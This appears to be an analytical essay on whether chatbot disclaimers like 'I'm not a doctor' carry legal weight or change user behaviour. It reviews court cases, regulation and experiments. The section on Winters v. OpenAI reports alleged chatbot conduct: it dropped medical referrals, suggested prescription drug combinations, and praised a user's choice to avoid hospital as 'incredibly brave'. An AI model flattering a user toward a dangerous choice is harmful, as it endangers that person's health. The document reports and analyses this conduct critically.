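- The terms of use told users to verify and revise any output before publishing it, and to take responsibility for what they published.

During the conversation, ChatGPT also warned Riehl that it had no internet access and that it had a knowledge cutoff date, which fell before the lawsuit began. These two warnings come close to specific caveats, because they gave him a reason to doubt this summary in particular.

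On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason decided the case for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds.

The first was that the output had no defamatory meaning. In Georgia, a statement can be defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it as describing actual facts. The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output that way. She relied on the messages about the link and the cutoff date, the general disclaimers, and Riehl's own experience. He knew that ChatGPT sometimes gave "flat-out fictional responses", and he had not believed this one.

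The second ground was fault. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done in OpenAI's place, or that OpenAI had done less. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters didn't contest it. The judge also counted the company's warnings in its favour. Walters argued that releasing ChatGPT at all was negligent, because OpenAI knew it would invent things. The judge rejected this because it would make the company liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. As a public figure on gun rights, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or likely to be false, and he couldn't.

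The third ground was damages. Walters admitted that the output had not harmed him, and he had never asked OpenAI to correct it, which Georgia law requires of anyone seeking punitive damages.

The warnings therefore supported the first two grounds and had nothing to do with the third. The three grounds were independent, so OpenAI would have won even if it had never warned anyone (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

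The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, calls the case so weak that it offers only limited insight into when a developer might be liable. But he adds that if disclaimers like these are enough to defeat a defamation claim, lawsuits of this kind can no longer succeed. Walters's lawyers had objected to letting disclaimers have that effect. In a brief reported in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), they compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but…" and asked whether a "liberal sprinkling of disclaimers" should be enough to avoid liability.

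The gossip comparison is a good one, because her preface has the same structure as "I'm not a doctor, but". The ruling doesn't really address it, though, because Riehl was an experienced user who sat on the foundation's board and already knew about the lawsuit. A reader who had only the line under the text box to go on might reasonably have believed the accusation, and a plaintiff whose customers believed it could have proved damages. Wolf River Electric's defamation suit over another false statement might test some of this. When Lambert described the suit in *Defamation in the AI Age*, the parties were still arguing about which court should hear it.

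In England a claimant doesn't have to show that the publisher was careless, so OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors would carry much less weight. But she does have to show serious harm to her reputation, and Walters would probably have lost in England too on that point.

None of the warnings in the case said anything like "I'm not a lawyer". The closest was the login notice that ChatGPT was not intended to give advice. Since the general and specific warnings all supported the same conclusion, the judge did not need to say which of them she would have found sufficient alone. *ChatGPT Output Can't Be Defamation, OpenAI Tells Ga. Court* (Johnson, 2025) reports that OpenAI had argued its warnings were "repeated, prominent, clear, and specific". A stock sentence in an answer would be hard to describe as specific.

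### Missing warnings in *Winters v. OpenAI*

In a claim about physical injury, a weak warning can become part of the case against the company. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. The details of his conversations below all come from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026). His lawyers wrote it, and its allegations were untested in court at the time of filing.

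Winters began using ChatGPT in June 2024. In October he asked why the top of his thigh went numb. ChatGPT listed possible causes, explained when to seek help and told him it was important to consult a healthcare provider. In February 2025 he asked about a prostate test. ChatGPT interpreted the result without telling him to consult a provider, and offered to help with a treatment plan. The complaint alleges that these reminders grew rarer as the conversations went on and eventually disappeared.

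By June he was having severe dizzy spells. ChatGPT allegedly diagnosed a nervous system disorder, told him to keep resting in his recliner and suggested combinations of prescription drugs. When he said that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". On 13 July he nearly died when blood clots blocked the arteries in both his lungs. His doctors attributed the clots to immobility, according to the complaint.

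Most of what the complaint calls disclaimers are referrals in the sense used here. The lawyers complain that ChatGPT stopped sending him to a doctor. They don't claim that it ever wrote "I'm not a doctor", or object that it didn't. The only standing notice they mention is the label "ChatGPT-4o can make mistakes. Check important info.", which they describe as small and meagre.

Two of the claims treat ChatGPT as a defective product, one because of its design and the other because of a failure to warn. The failure-to-warn claim reverses the argument from *Walters*. Under the California rule cited in the complaint, a manufacturer must warn consumers of dangers it knew or could have known about. OpenAI can't answer this claim merely by showing that it had a disclaimer, because the dispute is over whether the disclaimer was good enough. The complaint lists the dangers that a proper warning would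 have covered, including wrong medical advice and psychological dependence. "Can make mistakes" arguably covers the first, but hardly anyone would read it as a warning about the second.

eMarketer's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* adds that Winters also accuses the company of negligence and of practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI's public response, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*, was that ChatGPT is not a doctor. This may help against the idea that users took it for one. It doesn't answer the allegation that the advice itself was dangerous.

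A better defence is that Winters was responsible for his own decisions. Reason's *Don't Blame AI for Your Own Medical Problems*, an opinion piece, argues that ChatGPT and its competitors constantly tell users that the chatbots are not medical authorities and that users should consult their doctors. Flathers and colleagues found that referrals were common but statements that the model is not a doctor were rare, which supports only the second claim. Their counts are also averages over many short exchanges, so a court couldn't use them to establish what Winters read after months of conversation. The defence would be much weaker if the transcripts show that the referrals stopped. If they show that he read and ignored many referrals, a California jury could reduce his damages to reflect his share of the blame.

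Winters also has to prove that a better warning would have changed what he did, which depends partly on whether users notice warnings. And he has to persuade the court that a chatbot's advice is a product, as the complaint asserts, though this is open to dispute.

The Next Web calls the case reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice, but that depends on whether advice about mixing drugs counts as medical. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that two months earlier, the family of a student who died of an overdose sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had recommended mixing Xanax with kratom, a herbal drug.

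The Winters complaint also cites the October 2025 revision of OpenAI's usage policy, which it describes as a new ban on personalised medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. The revision came three months after Winters's embolism, so it can't have warned him.

### Regulators who ask for a notice

In Italy, the pressure on developers came from a regulator rather than an injured user, and nobody had to show that a false answer had hurt anyone. In June 2025, the Italian Competition Authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened an investigation into the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It suspected that DeepSeek had not told users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. ECC-Net Italia's *Antitrust launches investigation into DeepSeek over lack of disclosure on "Hallucinations"* explains that this could be an unfair commercial practice under the Italian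 Consumer Code.

The authority ended the case without deciding whether DeepSeek had broken the law. It accepted binding commitments instead, as Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026) reported in January. In April it announced the outcome together with similar cases against Mistral, a French developer, and the Turkish company behind the chatbot Nova AI. It imposed no fines, according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026).

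All three companies agreed to put permanent disclaimers in their chatbots, Reuters reported. Mistral's is to read something like "Le Chat may make mistakes. Please check responses", according to The Next Web's *Italy's antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*. DeepSeek also promised to translate its terms, which had existed only in English, into Italian and to invest in reducing false answers. GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, a lawyers' commentary, notes that the authority seemed to appreciate this last promise because it addressed the cause of the problem.

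So a regulator accepted a stock disclaimer very like the label that Winters's lawyers call meagre. The two positions don't really conflict. The Italian authority wanted consumers to know about a general weakness before they signed up and while they used the service, and a fixed sentence is enough for that. It didn't decide that the sentence would protect a company from someone who had followed a dangerous answer. The notices also appear on the website and in the app, so a developer can comply without training its model to write them.

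A bill proposed in New York, Senate Bill S7263, would make a notice compulsory but give chatbot owners and operators no legal protection for displaying it. The bill would bar a chatbot from giving any "substantive response, information, or advice" that licensing laws already stop an unlicensed person from giving. According to the law firm Dechert, users could sue whoever owns or runs the chatbot for their actual losses, and could recover legal costs if the violation was wilful.

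The chatbot's owner would have to tell users conspicuously that they were dealing with an AI system. The notice would have to be in the language of the conversation and, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, at least as large as the largest other text on the site. But Holland & Knight (2026) point out that this disclosure would not let owners waive or disclaim liability.

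The Workplace Privacy Report summarises this as a rule that a disclaimer alone is no defence. The other firms describe the provision slightly more narrowly, as being about telling users that the chatbot is not human. A company might therefore argue that the provision doesn't cover "this is not legal advice". That argument looks weak, because liability under the bill depends on what the chatbot told the user, not on what the company calls it.

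Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argues that the bill reaches far beyond the "impersonating" of professionals mentioned in its title and leaves courts to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. If that is right, training its model to answer less would protect a developer better than adding any disclaimer to the answer.

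The bill was not law when the firms wrote about it. It reached its third reading in the Senate on 4 March 2026 and still needed to pass both houses and get past the governor. A third reading doesn't guarantee passage. Open States' *S 7263* (2025) shows that the bill also reached that stage in May 2025 and went back to a committee in June.

### Meaningful warnings and contradictory ones

Two older bodies of American law address when a caution should give legal protection. They weren't written for chatbots, but they help answer the last two of the four questions.

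The first concerns company forecasts. Investors who lose money sometimes sue a public company whose forecast of sales or profits was wrong. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, the company can defeat such a suit if it labelled the statement as a forecast and accompanied it with "meaningful cautionary statements". These must identify important factors that could make the result differ from the forecast. The legislators who drafted the final text said boilerplate would not be enough.

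Suppose a manufacturer forecasts that its sales will rise by 10%. "Our forecasts may prove wrong" is boilerplate, since it fits any company's forecast. "A single customer buys 40% of our output, and its contract ends in March" identifies a specific risk that an investor can watch. Courts have also refused to credit warnings that something might happen when it had already happened. If the customer has already left, saying that it could leave is misleading.

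"I'm not a doctor" resembles the first warning, and "this is wrong if you also take a water pill" resembles the second. The comparison is limited because the law covers forecasts, whereas "that is safe" is closer to a claim about the present. A company can also escape liability without a meaningful caution if the investor can't prove that the company knew the forecast was false. And Congress was generous because it wanted companies to keep publishing forecasts, while nobody has passed an equivalent law to encourage medical advice from chatbots.

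The second body of law comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a representation or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. Small print may not correct a misleading headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. In its 2013 guidance on online advertising, the FTC said that a disclosure can qualify a claim but can't correct a false one. If the disclosure contradicts the claim, the advertiser has to change the claim.

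For the ibuprofen reply, this would mean rewriting "yes, that is safe" and leaving out "I'm not a doctor." But the FTC's rules mostly concern what a company tells people about its product, and it is unsettled whether a model's individual answer counts as a statement by the company. Users also can't sue under the federal ban themselves, so they have to rely on state consumer laws.

The rules fit marketing much better. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 for health questions, and says it is meant to support medical care and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". That wording probably also serves a regulatory purpose, because American law defines a medical device partly by whether its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. How much protection it gives depends on what the product does. If a user uploads a blood test, the notice is accurate when the reply explains how to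 prepare for an appointment, but not when it names the disease and a dose. In the second case, a court or regulator could look beyond the wording to how people foreseeably use the product.

### What the sentence adds to the terms of use

A user who reads "I'm not a doctor" has usually already accepted the company's terms and has a notice on her screen. The disclaimer gives the company extra protection only if it does something that the terms and the notice don't.

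| Where the disclaimer stands | What it can do | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Cap damages, choose the court or require arbitration | Binds only people who accepted the terms, and consumer law overrides some clauses |
| Screen | Reach every user, whatever the model writes | Can't address the particular answer |
| Answer | Stand beside the advice and stay with it when someone copies it | Creates no contract, and the model may leave it out |

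Terms of use are the strongest of these protections because they are a contract. For some years, OpenAI's terms have included an instruction not to treat output as a sole source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. The disclaimer "I'm not a doctor" therefore repeats a point the user has formally accepted, and it can't limit the company's liability to her.

The disclaimer does have one advantage over terms of service in an argument about what she knew. People click through terms without reading them, but the disclaimer appears in the transcript next to the advice she says she followed. It also reaches people who never accepted any terms. If her daughter asks the question and forwards the reply, the mother doesn't see the login notice or the line under the text box, so "I'm not a doctor" may be the only warning she gets. *Walters* doesn't settle how much weight a court would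 give that, since Riehl read the output on OpenAI's own site.

A disclaimer written by the model also creates a legal risk, because the model includes it in some answers and omits it from others. Winters's lawyers use the disappearance of the referrals as evidence against OpenAI, and other lawyers could do the same with a disclaimer that appeared only in some answers. A company that wants to be able to prove that it warned everyone would do better to rely on a notice that is always on the screen.

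So the stock disclaimer probably adds little to a company's existing terms and on-screen notice, and least in the cases companies have most reason to fear, where confident advice physically hurt someone. The Italian cases show that companies do face liability pressure to give some kind of notice. But that pressure gives a well-advised company only a weak reason to include this particular sentence in the answer, and a rather stronger reason to include referrals and specific warnings.

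A company's lawyers may still ask for a disclaimer such as "I'm not a doctor". They have to advise before the courts have ruled, the sentence is easy to add, and they may reasonably think it can't do much harm. But AEI, a think tank, reads *Walters* as encouraging developers both to warn users repeatedly and to work harder at reducing errors, and the disclaimer doesn't reduce errors. Testing its legal effect would require a case in which the answer given to an injured user included the disclaimer and a court had already found the terms and on-screen notice inadequate. The court in *Winters* may decide whether the on-screen label was adequate, but on the facts in the complaint it can't decide what "I'm not a doctor" would have added.

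## Measuring how users read the disclaimer

A user who asks about taking ibuprofen and gets the reply "I'm not a doctor, but yes, that is safe" may skip the disclaimer, or read it and take the drug anyway. How users respond to warnings matters to the court in *Winters* and to any developer deciding whether to keep the disclaimer. Several experiments since 2020 have produced conflicting results, partly because they measured different things.

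### Noticing, trusting, intending and acting

A disclaimer can affect a reader in at least four ways, and each takes a different method to measure.

| Outcome | In the ibuprofen exchange | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | She can say afterwards that the chatbot told her it wasn't a doctor | A recall question |
| Trusting | She thinks it less likely that the tablets are safe for her | A rating of accuracy or credibility |
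| Intending | She says she would ask a pharmacist | A question about what she would do next |
| Acting | She asks a pharmacist, or leaves the ibuprofen in the cupboard | An observed choice |

A reader who asks a model about painkillers may notice the disclaimer but dismiss it as legal boilerplate. She may trust the answer less but still take the tablets because she is in pain and the pharmacy is closed. Or she may believe the answer completely but ask a pharmacist anyway because the disclaimer reminded her that she could. So a disclaimer may have an effect even if an experiment finds no change in trust, and people who change their plans after reading one may not carry them out.

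### Why lower trust is not the goal

A disclaimer should help users rely on the chatbot appropriately, which means following its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A drop in users' trust doesn't by itself show that the disclaimer has done this.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclaimer | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Disclaimer A | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
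| Disclaimer B | 78% | 40% | 38 points |

Users who see disclaimer A reject more answers, both right and wrong, and are no better at telling them apart, whereas users who see disclaimer B mostly reject wrong answers.

Suppose the model gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. Disclaimer A stops users from accepting 10 wrong answers but makes them reject 90 right ones that they would otherwise have accepted. Disclaimer B stops them from accepting 20 wrong answers and makes them reject 18 right ones.

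Disclaimer A could still be worth having. If believing a wrong answer puts someone in hospital and rejecting a right one only means phoning a pharmacist, it is worth nine phone calls to prevent one hospital visit. But the disclaimer does more harm than good if the right answers people reject are "call an ambulance". To judge whether a fall in trust is good or bad, we need some idea of how much harm each kind of mistake does.

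An experiment that shows people only wrong answers can't distinguish A from B in this respect, because both would look like improvements. If it shows only right answers, both would look harmful. Most experiments on disclaimers show only one kind of answer.

### Many readers can't say what the disclaimer said

The clearest evidence on whether users notice a disclaimer comes from participants researchers had to exclude. *Always Check Important Information!* (Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle, 2025) reports three online experiments run between 2021 and 2024. Henestrosa's doctoral thesis, *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication* (2025), reprints the article in full. Participants read a short text about AI, then a science article they believed an AI had written, alone or with a human. Some saw only a basic definition of the technology, while others also read about its strengths or its limitations,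 such as language models having no real understanding.

The researchers then asked participants what the text had said. In the first experiment, 284 of 657 people (43%) answered wrongly. In the third, the 665 people who had passed the other checks saw a list of four statements and had to pick out the two they had just read; 154 (23%) failed.

These figures probably overstate inattention a little. In the first experiment, some people who had seen only the basic definition said that it emphasised AI's strengths, which may be a fair description of a text about what AI can do. But the participants were paid to read and saw the text before the article, while chatbot users are not paid to read the disclaimer and see it as a grey line under the chat box. Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle add that earlier studies of disclaimers, including one by Metzger and colleagues (2024), had the same problem.

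A spoken disclaimer is harder to miss. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore et al., 2021) tested one on voice assistants. Participants could say afterwards which assistants had used it, but some complained that it lengthened the reply and made the advice harder to follow.

Asking people how much a disclaimer influenced them is a poor way to find out whether they noticed it. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short paragraphs of advice about health, money and AI. Each paragraph had no disclaimer, one at the end in ordinary or bold type, or one in a banner at the top. The health version read "This is general information, not medical advice." After each paragraph, participants rated the disclaimer's influence on them from 1 to 5.

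| Placement | Average influence reported |
|---|---|
| No disclaimer | 3.12 |
| Ordinary type at the end | 3.23 |
| Banner at the top | 3.26 |
| Bold at the end | 3.40 |

People who saw no disclaimer still reported that it had a moderate influence, with a score of 3.12. The differences between the four placements were too small to rule out chance, so the study gives no reason to prefer bold type or a banner. It also doesn't show that placement is irrelevant, because a measure that produces a moderate score without a disclaimer would probably miss a real effect too.

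### Whether a disclaimer lowers trust or raises it

After excluding people who failed the checks, Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle were left with 341, 409 and 512 participants, who separately rated the credibility of the article and its source. The introductory text's description of AI barely affected ratings of the article. In the first experiment, a neutrally written piece on climate change scored 5.90 out of 7 after the text about AI's strengths and 5.65 after the one about its limitations, a difference that could easily be chance. Presenting the same facts in emotional language, with words like "terrifying", lowered the score by almost a point.

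Reading about AI's limitations lowered the source's credibility ratings in the second experiment but raised them slightly in the third. In the second, when participants thought an AI had written the article alone, they rated the source 6.32 after the basic definition and 5.51 after the text about limitations. This is a moderate drop, a little under half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings varied between people). In the third, the average ratings for articles by an AI alone were 5.66 with the text about limitations and 5.25 with no text. Reading about AI's strengths also raised the score.

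These results all come from people who had shown that they took in the text, so the effect on ordinary readers is presumably even smaller. Henestrosa and Kimmerle report that Metzger and colleagues, who tested disclaimers alongside an authoritative writing style, also found that information given beforehand had no effect on trust.

The rise in the third experiment bears on a popular claim that a disclaimer can backfire by making the chatbot seem honest. Todkar makes this claim in his subtitle, where he writes that AI disclaimers create overconfidence. His evidence is that some participants wrote, in answer to open questions, that a disclaimer suggested honesty or self-awareness. One said that the AI seemed to know its limits and that this increased their confidence. In the published results, Todkar compares trust across subjects and persuasive phrases, but not with and without a disclaimer.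 He also didn't compare trust in right and wrong advice, which he would need to do to show overconfidence.

The claim could still be true. Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle point to an older experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people who read an explanation of why an automated aid might make mistakes trusted it more, even when they shouldn't have. But in Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle's third experiment, praise for AI raised the source's credibility about as much as a list of AI's faults did, and honesty about faults can't explain the effect of praise. The researchers suggest that people who know little about the technology may take any extra information about it as a sign that the source is trustworthy.

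The interviews that Bickmore and colleagues held after their experiment suggest another reason for the confusion. Several people said the disclaimer made the assistant seem more professional. But one of them found the advice itself more credible without it, and another called it "Cover Yourself", something a company has to say. A reader can evidently think better of the company and worse of the answer, so a single trust rating may mix two opposite effects.

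A disclaimer may raise trust because users read it as a sign that the company is honest. A researcher could test this explanation by telling half the participants that the law requires every chatbot to display the disclaimer. If the explanation is right, the disclaimer should raise those participants' trust less, or not at all, because they would believe the company had no choice about displaying it.

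### Planning to get a second opinion

The strongest result in favour of disclaimers comes from a small experiment in spring 2020, in which Bickmore and colleagues had 32 people read scripted questions about medicines to four simulated voice assistants. One question came from a person on lisinopril who wanted a decongestant, and the assistant replied with information about Sudafed. Clinicians had judged all four replies harmful for the person asking. After two of the replies, each participant heard a disclaimer saying that the information was "not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor".

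The message the assistants spoke was a stock disclaimer, much like "this is not medical advice", and contained no instruction. The paper's abstract nevertheless describes it as an instruction not to act without first talking to a physician, and Reis and colleagues' account, given earlier, follows that description.

The researchers then asked the participants what they would do. The participants said they would contact a doctor or another health professional in 19 of the 64 cases with the disclaimer (30%) and in 4 of the 64 without it (6%).

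This is a large effect for one sentence, but in 70% of the cases where people heard harmful advice with a disclaimer, they still didn't plan to call anyone. Overall, participants said they would do what the assistant suggested in 54 of 128 cases. The published results don't show how many of those 54 cases included a disclaimer, so we can't tell whether it made anyone less likely to follow the advice. Without the disclaimer, the extra people who planned to call a doctor might have looked the medicine up rather than followed the advice. Every reply was harmful, so the experiment also can't show whether the disclaimer would have driven people away from good advice just as often.

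*But it sounded confident* used both right and wrong answers but controlled other factors less tightly. In August 2025, 115 adults, mostly from Germany, Britain and Switzerland, read 15 exchanges between a user and a chatbot about chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child's fever. An AI tool wrote the replies. The researchers classed ten as accurate and five as inaccurate, without a clinician's help. Seven of the replies contained a disclaimer. Every participant saw the exchanges in the same order and rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I would seek a second opinion after reading this advice".

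Agreement ranged from 50% to 89% for replies with a disclaimer. For replies without one, the highest figure was about the same and the lowest was 41%. (The 41% is probably a misprint. The paper also puts neutral answers at no more than 21% and disagreement at no more than 16%, so more than a fifth of the participants would be missing.)

Comparing the two ranges gives little evidence about disclaimers, because only one of the five inaccurate replies had a disclaimer, against six of the ten accurate ones. Participants mostly wanted a second opinion when the advice was wrong, so this uneven split could have hidden a real benefit from the disclaimers. Some of the replies also told the user to get medical help. Someone who follows advice to call the emergency services might tick the box for a second opinion, even though she would be seeing a doctor because she trusts the advice.

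The disclaimers also varied in wording. The researchers counted "I am an AI and cannot diagnose" and "Please consult a healthcare provider" as the same thing, although the first is a stock disclaimer and the second is a referral. They describe their findings as exploratory, and the study is best read as a warning against expecting any disclaimer to work everywhere.

### Following wrong advice when money is at stake

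It would be unethical to let participants take the wrong medication, so researchers who want to observe behaviour use harmless tasks and reward correct answers. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), 400 Americans answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated from photographs how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. They answered each question alone, read advice from GPT-4o that was good or bad at random, and then answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy.

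A quarter of the participants saw the advice unchanged. Another quarter saw it followed by a fixed reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem", because the chatbot might not know their full context. The rest saw uncertain words highlighted or had to work out the recommendation from hints. The researchers looked at cases where the advice differed from a participant's first answer, since participants had to choose between the two only in those cases.

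On the logic questions, people counted as following the advice if they switched to the suggested answer. On the jars, they could move part of the way towards the suggested number, so the researchers tried several cut-offs for how far counted as following it.

| Task | Reminder | Helpful advice followed | Unhelpful advice followed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | No | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
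| Logic questions | Yes | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Jars, moved more than halfway | No | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
| Jars, moved more than halfway | Yes | 74% | 53% | 21 points |
| Jars, moved almost all the way | No | 47% | 32% | 15 points |
| Jars, moved almost all the way | Yes | 39% | 21% | 18 points |

On the logic questions, the reminder looks even better than the invented disclaimer B, because people followed more of the helpful advice and less of the unhelpful advice. On the jars, it looks much more like disclaimer A.

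Bo and colleagues measured discrimination by dividing the share of helpful advice that people followed by the share of unhelpful advice that they followed. This ratio can rise slightly when people just become more cautious in general. For disclaimer A, it would rise from 1.33 to 1.40 even though the gap between the two shares stays at 20 points. On the logic questions, it rose from 1.17 to 1.62, which is too large an increase for this effect to explain.

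The change could still be due to chance. If the reminder had no effect, a difference that large would turn up about 4% of the time. But the researchers made twelve such comparisons, across three interventions and four ways of scoring the tasks, and only this one passed the usual 5% threshold. The participants' final accuracy also didn't differ significantly between the groups. The logic result justifies repeating the experiment before relying on the reminder.

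The reminder appeared on both good and bad advice, so participants couldn't use it to distinguish the two. If the effect is real, they must have worked out which advice was bad for themselves. That is possible with a logic question, because everything needed to check the answer is on the page. People looking at a jar of beans can't check an answer this way, because they can't count the beans hidden in the middle. The woman who asks about ibuprofen is in a similar position. She can't learn what it does to her kidneys by rereading "yes, that is safe", so she would need to read the leaflet or call a pharmacist.

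The time people spent on the advice counts against this explanation. People who saw the reminder spent about as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, as people who didn't, so if they checked more carefully, they did so without taking much longer.

Users won't necessarily learn from experience what the disclaimer leaves out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the chatbot that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

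The experiment didn't include a disclaimer, but it shows what can keep one from working. Users of a medical chatbot rarely get quick feedback on its advice. Worsening kidney function may cause no symptoms for some time, and a user who feels fine after taking the tablets will probably conclude that the advice was good.

### Why the results conflict

Some disclaimers tell the reader what to do, while others make a statement about status and leave her to draw the conclusion. This difference doesn't explain why some disclaimers worked and others didn't. The sentence that Bickmore and colleagues used was a statement about status, and it produced the largest change in any of these experiments. The reminder in the study by Bo and colleagues was an instruction, and it improved discrimination on one task at most.

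People may also hear an instruction where there isn't one. One participant in the voice experiment remembered the assistants saying "consult your doctor", which they never did. The disclaimer did name a doctor as the better source, which may explain the mistake. Nobody in these studies tested this by attaching an instruction and a status statement to the same answer.

The task is a more promising explanation, because Bo and colleagues showed the same people the same reminder on both tasks. But a significant result on one task and a non-significant result on the other don't show that the tasks differ. Each group supplied only about 170 usable answers per task, and the researchers don't report a direct test of the difference. The jar advice was also longer, so participants may have overlooked the reminder more easily.

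The tone of the answer seems to matter in some studies and not in others. In the first experiment by Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle, emotional language changed credibility far more than any disclaimer did. Bickmore and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow harmful advice when the assistant first repeated their question correctly (33 of 64 cases) than when it garbled the question (21 of 64). An assistant that appears to understand the question may therefore undo some of a disclaimer's effect.

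In *But it sounded confident*, participants rated how confident each reply sounded on a seven-point scale, and it made little difference whether the wording was tentative or confident. The three wrong replies with confident wording scored about 4.0, while the five accurate replies with tentative wording scored between 4.9 and 5.7. People seem to have rated a reply as confident when they believed it. The researchers hadn't checked beforehand that readers could recognize the intended tone, so this result doesn't show that tone has no effect on how people read a disclaimer.

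A more mundane explanation fits the evidence at least as well. The disclaimer may have a better chance of making a difference when people hear it at the moment they have to choose. Participants in the voice experiment could not skip the disclaimer and were asked what they would do next. Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle put theirs in a text that many people failed to take in, and then asked whether a science article was credible, which gave readers nothing to decide.

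### What happens after the hundredth disclaimer

People stop responding to a warning they see constantly, especially if nothing bad follows. Psychologists call this habituation, and designers of medical equipment call it alarm fatigue. It should affect a stock disclaimer more than most warnings, because the wording never changes. A user who notices that the disclaimer accompanies every answer, right or wrong, also has a sensible reason to ignore it.

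None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure whether people start to ignore a disclaimer after seeing or hearing it many times. Participants in the voice study heard the disclaimer twice, and Bickmore and colleagues say that they examined only first impressions. Some participants predicted that if the disclaimer followed every reply, they would stop taking it seriously and give up on the assistant altogether. People aren't always good at predicting their own habits, but the researchers also cite studies in which people paid less attention to warnings on products they knew well.

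Todkar reports evidence of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring anything that looks like a standard notice. For paragraphs about AI, people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.11 when it was a banner at the top and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. These ratings can't support that conclusion, because they differ by only 0.01 and people were rating the influence of a sentence that, in one case, wasn't there.

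If habituation is strong, even the encouraging results apply mainly to new users. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed reminder to work best in short or occasional use, such as a tutoring chatbot that a student opens before an exam. For longer use, they suggest working the reminder into the conversation in varying words, or showing it only when errors are especially likely. Varying the words might hold people's attention for longer but would give them no more information about error. Showing the reminder selectively would give it a likelihood ratio above 1, so users would have a reason to keep reading it.

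A proper test of habituation to the disclaimer would give people the same chatbot for several weeks, with the disclaimer on every answer for one group and on a few answers for another. The researchers would slip in some wrong but harmless answers at the start and again at the end. If habituation occurred, the group that always saw the disclaimer would accept more of the wrong answers at the end than at the start. The test would also need a third group that saw no disclaimers, since people may come to trust any chatbot more as they get used to it.

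### Which experiments tested the pairing

Few of these experiments put a stock disclaimer next to a confident answer, and none did so with medical answers in a way that could measure whether users relied on them appropriately.

| Study | Caution tested | Answer | Right and wrong answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bickmore and colleagues | Stock disclaimer | Mostly unhedged, though some replies sidestepped the question | Wrong only | Intention |
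| *But it sounded confident* | Stock disclaimers and referrals, mixed | Some confident, some tentative | Both, but only one wrong answer had a disclaimer | Trust and intention |
| Bo and colleagues | Fixed reminder to verify | Committed | Both, at random | Choice in a task |
| Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle | Text about AI before an article | Science article | No comparison | Trust |
| Todkar | Stock disclaimer | General guidance | No comparison | Trust and reported influence |

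*But it sounded confident* contains one example of a confident wrong answer with a stock disclaimer. A user asked about heartburn, and the chatbot replied that it is "never dangerous" and that she should "just ignore it", then added that this was no substitute for a professional opinion. Most participants (89%) said they would seek a second opinion. Almost the same percentage said so about an equally confident wrong reply about a rash that had no disclaimer.

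We can't learn much about the ibuprofen reply from that comparison, because 77% of participants disagreed that the heartburn advice was accurate. People doubt a claim like "never dangerous" without any prompting. "Yes, that is safe" about a common painkiller is much easier to believe, so a disclaimer would have more room to reduce readers' confidence in it.

Bo and colleagues come closest to testing how a stock disclaimer attached to a confident answer affects behaviour. Participants had to decide whether to follow a chatbot's definite recommendation, and the reminder shown with it never changed. But the reminder included an instruction to verify the answer, which "I'm not a doctor" doesn't, and the stakes were low, since a wrong guess about jellybeans cost a few cents.

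In the missing experiment, participants would play someone on lisinopril whose medical details are on a card. Half the cards would describe the healthy woman of forty, and half the woman of seventy-eight on a water pill. All participants would ask about ibuprofen and get the answer "yes, that is safe", with or without "I'm not a doctor, but" in front of it. They could press a button to open the medicine's leaflet, which takes a minute to read. They would then decide whether to take the tablets, and would earn a bonus if the decision was right for the person on their card.

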